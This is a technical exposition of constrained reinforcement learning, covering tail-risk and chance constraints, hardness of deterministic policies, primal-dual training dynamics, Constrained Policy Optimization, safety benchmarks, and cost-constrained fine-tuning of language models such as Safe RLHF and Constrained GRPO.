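Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, though one run in ten has a cost four times the limit. They measure this risk by the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is 100 in this example.

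A limit on average cost also loosely limits the average over the worst tenth of runs. If costs are never negative, that average can't be more than ten times the overall mean, so a limit of 25 keeps it to at most 250. But if a cost of 250 means a wrecked robot, the limit still allows one run in ten to end that way.

Tetteh and Fleming tested agents trained with five standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 on average cost. The worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations of method and task, the overall average was also over the limit, so only one combination shows that an agent can meet the limit and still have very costly runs. In that case, Constrained Policy Optimization had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139 and accounted for about 73% of its total cost. It also did the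 task badly, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best methods.

Counting violations is also not enough, because the count ignores their size. In one comparison in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method went over budget in 18% of runs, by about 12 each time, and another in 36% of runs, by about 6 each time. Averaged over all runs, the excess was about 2.2 for both.

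Whether a designer can shrink the tail of high-cost runs depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of runs still had an average cost above about 130. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within the budget and kept the return, including one that just trained with a lower limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled only when runs that are both safe and rewarding are common, as they were in the running tasks. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause.

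### Stricter limits on single runs

Here cₜ is the cost of step t, Xₜ is the total cost through step t, and H is the last step. The table defines the main alternatives and gives the courier's best probability p of taking the short route under each when d = 0.25.

| Constraint | Requirement | Best p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[X_H] ≤ d | 0.25 | 7 |
| Chance | P(X_H > d) ≤ δ, here with δ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
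| Tail | Average of X_H over the worst 10% of runs ≤ d | 0.025 | 6.1 |
| Probability-one | P(X_H ≤ d) = 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Anytime | P(Xₜ ≤ d at every step t) = 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Per-step | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 at every step t | 0 | 6 |

The last three constraints have the same effect on the courier because a single trip is either free or over the limit, but in other problems they can differ. Probability-one and anytime constraints differ only if costs can be negative, since otherwise the running total never falls. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car's fuel, where refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose a car starts with a full 10-litre tank, and its route needs 12 litres to reach a station where it takes on 10. The total at the end is 2, which is within the 10-litre limit and so meets the probability-one constraint. The anytime constraint rules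 this route out because the total would pass 10 before the car reached the station, leaving it without fuel.

A chance constraint limits how often the agent exceeds its budget, but not by how much. If a trip through the corridor cost 100 instead of 1, a courier under the chance constraint would still take the short route on a tenth of its trips, while a courier under the limit on expected cost would cut back to one trip in 400. McMahan and Zhu also point out that under a chance constraint, an agent that has already exceeded its budget has no reason to avoid further costs. The best action can therefore depend on what happened earlier in the run, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) allows policies to use that history.

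A limit on expected cost can sometimes guarantee a chance constraint. If the cost counts the steps spent in unsafe states, the probability of ever entering one is at most the expected number of such steps, so a limit of 0.01 keeps that probability to at most 1%. Wachi and colleagues classify this as a conservative approximation. For example, if every run that enters an unsafe state spends 50 steps there, the limit allows only one such run in 5,000, while the chance constraint would allow one in 100.

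A per-step constraint prevents any single high-cost action, but it allows a long series of low-cost actions to add up to a large total. For example, a hundred steps at a cost of 0.2 each meet a per-step limit of 0.25 but total 20. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links per-step and cumulative limits by calculating each step's limit from the remaining budget and time. Wachi and colleagues also list a weaker per-step constraint that limits only the *expected* cost of each step. This again averages over runs, so the courier could go back to p = 0.25.

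An example from McMahan and Zhu, with numbers added, shows what can go wrong when we try to get the same protection by lowering the limit on expected cost. A job has two steps and a budget of 1. The first step costs 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can earn 10 at a cost of 1, or do nothing.

| Policy at the second step | Expected reward | Expected cost | Chance of spending 2 |
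|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Take the reward only if the first step was free | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A limit of 1 on expected cost doesn't distinguish these two policies. To rule out all overruns by the coin-tossing agent, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.5. No agent could then earn any reward, because the first step has an expected cost of 0.5. The anytime constraint allows the second policy and forbids the first, but the agent has to track its accumulated cost, for instance by including it in its state.

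(McMahan and Zhu use a variant of this example to argue that overruns can be arbitrarily large. In the variant, the unavoidable first step can exceed the budget on its own, so no policy could meet the anytime constraint. An optional gamble makes the point better. One chance in a thousand of a cost of 250 has an expected cost of only 0.25.)

McMahan and Zhu also prove that an agent under an anytime constraint never needs to randomise if it tracks its cumulative cost. If a policy randomises between several actions and never exceeds the budget, all of those actions must be safe, so the agent can always choose the one with the highest expected reward. The same reasoning fails for a limit on expected cost, where the courier may sometimes take the short route but would exceed the limit if it always did.

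A constraint that protects every run is easier to replace with a single reward than one that protects only the average. If the agent tracks its accumulated cost, as in Sauté RL, then removing the actions that could exceed the limit leaves an ordinary MDP with a single reward.

### Limits that hold after every history

A standard limit applies only to the expected cost measured from the start of a run. A policy can therefore incur little cost at first and later reach a state where the expected future cost is far higher than the designer would accept. Discounting adds to the problem by shrinking later costs. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 8 that is twenty steps away counts for less than 1.

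Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the future cost to stay within a bound at every point in the run. For every history h that the policy can produce, ending in state s at step t:

E[ cₜ + γ cₜ₊₁ + γ² cₜ₊₂ + … given h ] ≤ θ(s)

Here θ(s) is a bound the designer chooses for state s, and discounting restarts at step t. Gan and Mandal give the example of a robot that arrives at a narrow passage near people. Its risk of collision from that point on should be acceptable, even if its average risk was low at the start of the run.

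An anytime constraint limits the cost already incurred, whereas a subprocess constraint limits the expected cost still to come. Because a subprocess constraint limits only an expectation, some runs can still exceed the bound. For the courier, its effect depends on where the model assigns the cost. If the robot incurs the cost at the depot when it chooses a route, the expected future cost there is p, so a bound of 0.25 still allows p = 0.25. If the robot incurs the cost in the corridor, the expected future cost on entering the corridor is 1, so a bound of 0.25 in that state rules out the short route.

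In a standard CMDP, stationary policies are enough because they can match the occupancy measure of any other policy. Gan and Mandal show that stationary policies are not enough here. In their example, retold with depots, half of all runs start at depot 1 and half at depot 2, and both depots lead to the same junction. At the junction, the agent can take a safe action with no reward or cost, or a risky action with a reward and a cost of 1 each. The run then ends. The cost bound is 0 at depot 1 and 1 at depot 2 and the junction.

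A stationary policy takes the risky action with the same probability q wherever the run began. From depot 1, its expected future cost is γq, and the bound there is 0, so q must be 0. Every feasible stationary policy therefore earns 0.

A policy that remembers the starting depot can take the risky action only on runs from depot 2. The expected future cost is then 0 from depot 1 and γ from depot 2, and at the junction it is 0 or 1 depending on the history. All of these are within the bounds, and the policy earns γ/2, or 0.45 if γ = 0.9. (Adding the starting depot to the state would work equally well here, but the designer would have to know that the depot matters.)

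Even finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is hard. Gan and Mandal prove that for every discount factor there are fixed tolerances ε and δ for which it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy that exceeds each bound by at most δ and earns within ε of the best feasible stationary policy.

Their proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a subprocess-constrained problem. The goal of the puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause is a condition with three terms, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄". Each run begins at a random clause. The agent picks one of the clause's terms and moves to the state for that term's variable, where it chooses "true" or "false". The costs and bounds let a run earn the full reward only if this choice makes that term true.

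A stationary policy must act the same way at a variable regardless of which clause the run came from, just as the puzzle requires one value for each variable. Finding the best stationary policy would therefore show whether all the clauses can hold at once. Approximating the best policy is also hard, because it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles that have a solution from puzzles in which at most a certain fraction of the clauses, somewhat over 7/8, can hold. An agent with memory avoids this difficulty because it can choose a different value for the same variable after each clause.

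For policies with memory, Gan and Mandal give a method called value-set iteration. It runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. For each state, it keeps a set of pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a feasible policy might achieve from there. Each set starts large enough to contain every possible pair. The method repeatedly removes pairs that break the state's bound, or that the agent can't produce by combining an immediate reward and cost with pairs still available in the next states.

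During a run, the agent stores one target pair and replaces it after each step with a target for the new state, so two numbers summarise its history. The method rounds pairs to a grid to keep the sets manageable. The resulting policy earns a reward within ε of the best that any feasible policy can achieve, and it exceeds each bound by at most δ. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

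A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With γ = 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, the grid has about 16 million points for each state. Gan and Mandal's software avoids checking them all, but the only example they report has four states and five actions. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of costs, and the method requires known transition probabilities.

### Limits on temporal-logic goals

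Some goals specify which events should keep happening rather than how much reward they bring. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such goals, many of which reduce to recurrence, or visiting certain states infinitely often. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, add a constraint to these goals. For example, a robot might maximise the probability that it keeps servicing a set of locations for ever, subject to the probability that it always returns to its charger staying above a threshold.

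In one of their examples, an agent can wait or leave. Leaving takes it to a goal or a trap with equal probability, and it must avoid the trap with probability at least 0.9. It does best by leaving in 20% of runs, reaching the goal in 10% and the trap in 10%. No stationary policy achieves this, because an agent that leaves with a fixed positive probability at each step will eventually leave, and half the time it will end up in the trap. The agent has to decide at the start of each run whether to leave, and keep to that decision.

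Wagner and colleagues prove that if such a problem has a feasible policy, it has an optimal one that starts by choosing at random between two stationary policies. These two policies may also need to randomise. Both can be deterministic if the agent has one extra bit of memory to record which of the two sets of states it visited last.

They also claim that constrained problems capture trade-offs that "cannot be expressed by unconstrained recurrence alone". The reasoning is the same as for the courier: an unconstrained recurrence goal always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, but no such policy solves the example with the trap. The claim is correct for goals on the same states. It doesn't mean that these constraints protect individual runs any better, because a probability is also an average over runs. In the example, a tenth of all runs end up in the trap permanently.

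### Objections to randomising

Some designers would accept a limit on average cost but not a random policy, even when that policy is the best one within the limit. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are easier to predict and implement, help several agents coordinate, and avoid the accountability problem that random choices raise.

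Drawing one deterministic policy at random before each run partly solves this problem. The car would then behave consistently throughout a journey, though its passengers could still ask why it drew that policy. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to search for a single deterministic policy that meets the limits, which can be very hard.

*Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), by Eugene Feinberg, connects the search to the problem of deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every town exactly once. That problem is NP-hard. A version of the argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows why even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard.

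Let each town be a state and each road out of it an action. The agent starts in its home town and earns 1 each time it leaves home, with γ = 0.5. A stationary deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given town, so the agent either never gets home or gets home every m steps. If it gets home every m steps, its return is 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ). On a map of four towns, with no road from home straight back to itself, there are four possibilities, since the agent either never gets home or gets home every 2, 3 or 4 steps.

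| Steps between visits home | Return |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 8/7 |
| 4 | 16/15 |
| Never returns | 1 |

Suppose two constraints require the return to be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15. The only deterministic policies that meet both are those that get home every four steps. Such a policy must visit all four towns on each trip, because if it reached a town other than home twice on the way, it would repeat the same loop forever and never get home. So a feasible deterministic policy exists if and only if the map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

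An agent that can randomise avoids the puzzle. On a map that allows both, it could go home every two steps in a fifth of runs and never go back in the rest. Its average return would be 1/5 × 4/3 + 4/5 × 1 = 16/15, even if the map has no Hamiltonian cycle. The difficulty also arises only with at least two constraints, because with one, minimising the cost as an ordinary MDP shows whether the constraint can be met.

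This proof applies only to policies without memory, since an agent with memory could pass through the same town twice and still get home on the fourth step. But finding the best deterministic policy is still hard with memory. Suppose there is one state, and at each step the agent can accept or refuse an item with a known value and weight. If the value is the reward, the weight is the cost and the cost limit is a bag's capacity, the agent has to solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

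The knapsack problem is easy to solve approximately, and McMahan (2024) extends methods for it to constrained MDPs. The resulting algorithm finds a deterministic policy that obeys the limit exactly and earns close to the best possible reward. It handles a single constraint, which can limit the expected cost, the total cost with probability one, or the accumulated cost at every step (an anytime constraint).

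*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for problems with several constraints of different kinds, including chance constraints, for which no such algorithm was known. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one but may exceed each limit by a small amount ε. For a chance constraint, overruns of up to ε don't count, and the probability of a larger overrun may exceed its limit δ by up to ε.

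The 2025 algorithm gives the agent an artificial budget to divide among the possible next states at each step. This turns a limit on the whole run into a rule about which divisions the agent may choose. The algorithm rounds these budgets so it has fewer cases to consider.

The guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest. With H steps and S states, the bound on running time grows as H⁷S⁶ for one constraint and H¹³S¹⁰ for two. For ten steps and ten states, these factors alone are 10¹³ and 10²³. McMahan also proves that if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy within ε of every limit is NP-hard. This result does not apply to randomised policies under limits on expected cost, because each extra limit adds only one row to the linear program.

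## How constrained policies are learned

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't use a linear program, and usually relies on primal-dual training, which alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy a little on the weighted reward r − λc, using any method for ordinary reinforcement learning. It then estimates the policy's expected cost, and raises the multiplier λ if the cost is over the limit or lowers it if the cost is under. ("Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.)

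The goal is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, but in practice the policy and the multiplier can oscillate around it without converging.

### Why the policy swings between extremes

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the problem with one state and two actions. Let x be the probability of taking the first action, which has a reward of −1, while the second has a reward of 0. A constraint requires x to be at least 1/2. The agent therefore has to minimise x subject to x ≥ 1/2, and the answer is x = 1/2. Written as a quantity for the policy to minimise, the Lagrangian is

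L(x, λ) = x + λ(1/2 − x)

The agent minimizes the Lagrangian, whose slope in x is 1 − λ, so it lowers x when λ is below 1 and raises x when λ is above 1. The multiplier λ rises while x is below 1/2 and falls while x is above 1/2.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes much more slowly than x. Then x soon drops to 0 and stays there while λ slowly rises. Once λ passes 1, x rises to 1 and λ slowly starts to fall. Smaller steps for λ keep it closer to 1, but x still reaches 0 or 1 before λ reverses. In Szepesvári's simulation, where both step sizes shrink over time, λ settles at 1 while x keeps swinging between 0 and 1, the two deterministic policies.

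If λ is the faster variable, it rises above 1 soon after x falls below 1/2, and drops below 1 soon after x rises above 1/2. Each time, x turns back before going far, and its swings shrink as its step size does. In the simulation, x now converges to 1/2, but λ does not settle.

Szepesvári observed in 2020 that nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that updated the policy and the multiplier λ at different speeds had updated λ more slowly. The agent then faces an almost fixed reward at any moment, which simplifies the analysis and lets researchers reuse existing algorithms. However, this method finds the right multiplier but not the right policy. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that updating λ faster than the policy works, and found that method's slow convergence worrying even in this tiny example.

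Updating x and λ at equal speeds doesn't help either. Let u = x − 1/2 and v = λ − 1 be their offsets from the solution. A simultaneous update with step size α changes u to u + αv and v to v − αu, which multiplies u² + v² by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the distance from the solution doubles about every 140 updates until x hits 0 or 1. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that the same outward spiral occurs in all problems of this bilinear form.

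### Ways to stop the swings

Over a long run, the swinging policy spends about half its time near each extreme, so its average is right. Older convergence proofs therefore apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the designer must store all these policies and draw one at random to deploy, so the deployed policy meets the limit only on average over the draws. In the one-state problem, about half of the draws would give a policy that rarely takes the required action.

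An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared distance from the limit, here (κ/2)(1/2 − x)². At λ = 1, the plain Lagrangian has the same value for every x, but the augmented one is lowest only at x = 1/2. The penalty also damps the spiral. With κ = 1 and α = 0.1, u² + v² shrinks by about 9% per update on average instead of growing by 1%. The penalty is zero at the limit, so it doesn't move the solution. It makes the agent respond to the current violation as well as to the violations accumulated in λ.

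Li and colleagues use "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from the last two gradients. If the multiplier's latest gradient is g and the previous one was g′, the update uses 2g − g′ as a guess at the next gradient. This counteracts the rotation by accounting for how the other variable is likely to change.

The remedy with the most theory behind it is the entropy bonus, which leaves exactly one best policy for each λ. However, a small bonus τ makes that policy sensitive to small errors in λ. For the courier, taking the short route on a quarter of trips requires λ = 4.11 when τ = 0.1 and λ = 4.011 when τ = 0.01. In both cases, setting λ to 4 raises that share to half. A larger τ makes the policy less sensitive to such errors, but can reduce reward because it favours randomness for its own sake.

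Lu and colleagues use this bonus, together with a small penalty on λ², to prove that the final policy converges. They count the policy-gradient evaluations needed to bring both the lost reward and the violation down to about ε.

| Method | Evaluations needed, ignoring logarithms | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised, one constraint | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, policy nearly optimal before each change of λ | 1/ε² | 4 times |
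| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per change of λ | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, with a good initial policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |

Each change to λ is small, so the previous policy is already close to the best one for the new λ, and one policy update is enough to keep it close. At the end, the algorithm fixes λ and optimises the policy for that value alone, which would be the scalarisation fallacy without the entropy bonus.

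Most earlier proofs assumed that a run could begin in any state. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption but still assume that some policy stays strictly within every limit. Their main theorems also require exact values for each policy and a table of action probabilities. Their extension to larger problems covers policies built on a linear score, and the results do not guarantee that a deep neural network will converge.

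### Constrained Policy Optimization

Even when primal-dual training ends with a policy that meets the limit, the agent can break the limit for a long time before λ grows large enough to prevent it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant to keep every policy during training within the limit, or close to it.

Their method, CPO, uses advantages. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a once in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same thing for cost. At each update, CPO looks for a new policy π near the current policy πₖ:

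- maximise E[ A(s, a) ]
- subject to C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The averages are over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take there. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities change. The policies that satisfy the last condition form the "trust region". The agent has data only from the current policy, so its estimates are reliable only for similar policies.

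The cost estimate is slightly wrong because the new policy will visit different states. The trust region limits how different they can be, which gives a bound on the violation:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows a cost 140 above the limit, even though the discounted total can't exceed 100 if each step's cost is at most 1.

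Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that always keeps the policy within the cost limit if it starts there. However, this update penalises policy changes so heavily that the steps become very small when γ is close to 1, so they chose the trust region instead. The practical algorithm also uses sampled runs to make linear approximations of the reward and cost, then shortens the step if the estimated cost is too high. If a bad update leaves no permitted step, the algorithm ignores the reward and only reduces cost. For a safety margin, most of the experiments added the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which was learned, to the cost.

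CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind as it can in primal-dual training. In simulated tasks where robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs, CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit, while the primal-dual method often overshot or undershot. A four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost shot up because the multiplier λ was suddenly far too low.

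Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In the circle task, the four-legged robot incurred enormous costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn reward with a penalty of 5. This looks like the courier's abrupt switch at its break-even penalty. But they tested no penalties between 1 and 5, so the results show that fixed penalties are hard to tune, but not whether a value in that range would have worked.

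Later results for CPO are less favorable. *SteinGate* (2026) compares it with newer methods on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The paper reports that CPO earned fairly high returns, but its cost stayed close to the limit or above it, and it often violated the constraint during training.

### Results on safety benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of handling cost on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Most of the methods build on PPO, a popular algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning that restricts how much each update can change the policy. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting and a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. In the table, a method wins a task if it earns the most reward among methods that finish within the limit.

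| Method | Treatment of cost | Wins out of 24 | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Also uses the current excess and its trend to set the multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
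| FOCOPS | Bounds the expected cost within a trust region | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when under the limit, cuts cost when over it | 3 | 58% |

PPOLag met the limit most often but rarely earned the most reward. P3O, which did so most often, broke the limit on more than a quarter of all tasks. PPOCost met the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks but only two of the eight hardest, while PPOLag met it on seven of the easiest and all eight of the hardest. PPOLag's adjustable multiplier therefore helped most on the hardest tasks.

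In this comparison, PPOCost's fixed penalty did not work on the hard tasks, but one tuned differently might. The robots can trade reward for cost gradually, for instance by passing a hazard at a slightly greater distance, so a suitable penalty may select a policy that uses most of the allowance. A fixed penalty can't do this for a courier with two routes.

The rankings are also fragile. Tomilin and colleagues found that changing one general PPO setting, unrelated to safety, raised the reward of three methods on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The 95% confidence interval for a final score was about ±90% of the mean with two training runs and ±22% with five. Robots that learned from camera images did worse still, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful from the images, even when the cost was ignored.

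### Safe at the end or safe throughout

The percentages in the table describe average cost after training, but an agent can finish under the limit after spending most of its training over it. In *SteinGate*'s Safety Gymnasium tests, Lagrangian versions of PPO and the related algorithm TRPO stayed above the limit for long periods. This doesn't conflict with the result in *CRAX*, because the tasks and settings differ.

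Violations during training do no harm in simulation, where only the final policy matters, but a robot that learns in a real corridor causes collisions while λ is still rising. Starting with a high λ only partly solves this. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in their simplest tasks, the agent kept within the limit but could lose much of its reward. The protection also fades as λ falls, and the agent may then discover a new behaviour that violates the constraint before λ can rise again.

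To stay within a cost limit throughout training, an agent needs some knowledge in advance, because otherwise it has to try actions to find out which have high costs. CPO's stricter update avoids this only by assuming a feasible initial policy and accurate estimates of how small policy changes will affect costs. The convergence proofs of Lu and colleagues give no guarantees about the policies the agent tries during training.

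### Harmfulness as a cost in language models

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) applied constrained training to language models. Developers commonly fine-tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward. Safe RLHF instead trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) formulates the resulting problem as maximising the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. Training uses PPO to update the language model, adjusts λ throughout, and adds a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point.

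The original threshold was 0, and costs can be negative, so many clearly harmless answers can make up for a few very harmful ones.

The KL penalty matters for whether the constraint adds any expressive power. For each fixed λ, it leaves exactly one best policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( [ r(x, y) − λ c(x, y) ] / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_ref is the starting model, β is the size of the KL penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As λ rises, the expected cost falls smoothly. So for any binding limit that some policy can stay strictly below, there is a λ whose unique best policy has an expected cost equal to the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to reduce the constrained problem to a search for λ, a single number.

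With the same KL penalty, a fixed weight can therefore select any policy that a constraint of this kind can. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the KL penalty, like the entropy bonus, isn't a Markov reward. The constraint still saves the designer from finding the weight. In a small example from Li and colleagues, a model chooses between two answers to one prompt, the first earning 1 and the second 0. The model starts by giving the first answer 30% of the time, which is also the most the constraint allows. With β = 0.05, the only optimal share for the first answer is 30% at a fixed weight of λ = 1, but 54% at λ = 0.95 and 14% at λ = 1.05.

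On this example, ordinary primal-dual updates with large steps never converged, while the optimistic updates did. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than the ordinary version. Li and colleagues had chosen step sizes to make the ordinary version unstable, so the result is evidence of robustness to bad settings. The scores come from the same reward and cost models used in training, so they don't show whether people would find the answers safer. The main comparison also has no fixed-weight baseline, so it doesn't show whether the optimistic version does better in practice than a well-chosen fixed weight.

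*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) replaces the limit on average harm with a chance constraint and compares two ways of training under it. One keeps the constraint satisfied at every stage of training, and the other is a primal-dual method that needs less computation. The two scored within 0.02 of each other on three tasks, but the first caused less harm on two of them. Both used the same constraint, so this advantage comes from the training algorithm.

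### Constrained GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict returns. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds cost limits and adjustable multipliers to GRPO, and finds that the normalisation interferes with the multipliers.

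The obvious approach is to combine the reward R and the costs Cₖ into one score, S = λ_R R − Σ λₖCₖ, and then normalise it. The multipliers, including λ_R for the reward, add up to 1. Let σ_R, σₖ and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, cost k and the combined score within the group, and let Z_R and Zₖ be the reward and cost after normalising each separately. The advantage is then

A = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) Z_R − Σ (λₖ σₖ / σ_S) Zₖ

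The weight on each normalised cost is therefore λₖσₖ/σ_S instead of λₖ, so it also depends on how much that cost varies within the group and on everything else in the score.

For example, suppose that all eight runs in a group reach their goal and one of them crosses lava. Every run gets the same reward, so only the lava cost varies. After normalisation, the run that crossed lava has an advantage of −2.65 whether the cost multiplier λ is 0.01 or 0.5, because λ cancels out. Changing λ therefore has no effect on what the agent learns from this group.

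To remedy this, Girgis and colleagues normalise each component before combining them, so that A = λ_R Z_R − Σ λₖZₖ. The lava run's advantage is then −0.026 with a multiplier of 0.01 and −1.32 with a multiplier of 0.5.

This does not restore the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Normalising the combined score divides everything in a group by the same number, so it keeps the intended ratio of raw reward to raw cost within that group, but it gives too much weight to groups with little variation. Normalising each component separately makes λ act predictably but changes the ratio of raw reward to raw cost. λ can still rise until the agent meets its limit, but the resulting policy may not earn the most reward possible within that limit.

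They first tested both versions in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal, with 1% limits on stepping on lava and running low on battery. When the agent normalised the combined score, both rates soon fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards the 1% limits. They also trained agents with fixed weights. When these agents normalised the combined score, a lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated lava crossings. With separate normalisation, the lava rate changed gradually with the weight, so fixed weights could also produce intermediate rates.

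The next test used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to plan four-second driving trajectories. The constraints required 99% success at avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety with progress and comfort. In the synthetic scenes, the car starts from disturbed positions.

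| Training method | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Informed fixed weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| PPO with adjustable multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined score | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |

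Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation did best on real scenes, and PPO with multipliers did best on synthetic ones. Most of the gain over fixed weights on real scenes came from adjusting the multipliers, since even the combined-score version reached 0.743. The best version missed its 99% targets on real scenes, reaching 95.7% for collisions, 92.8% for the drivable area and 98.9% for direction. It also made less progress along the route than the model it started from.

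Testing two sets of fixed weights is not enough to show that no fixed weights would do as well. The informed weights gave 80% of the total to staying in the drivable area, yet the agent was worse at this after training than before, which suggests that these weights were far from the best available.

In the last experiment, Qwen2.5 models of three sizes solved grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was for short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and giving a whole number. The main comparison was with GDPO, an earlier method that also normalises each component separately but has no adjustable multipliers. Constrained GRPO answered 71% of problems correctly with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 63% for GDPO. The figures were 80% and 77% with the 3-billion model, and 89% and 77% with the 7-billion model. PPO with multipliers was slightly more accurate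 than Constrained GRPO at the largest size (89.1% to 88.7%) but much less accurate at the other two. At the largest size, GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens and Constrained GRPO's 257, so the two methods reached different trade-offs between brevity and correctness. A larger fixed weight on correctness in GDPO might have closed much of the accuracy gap.
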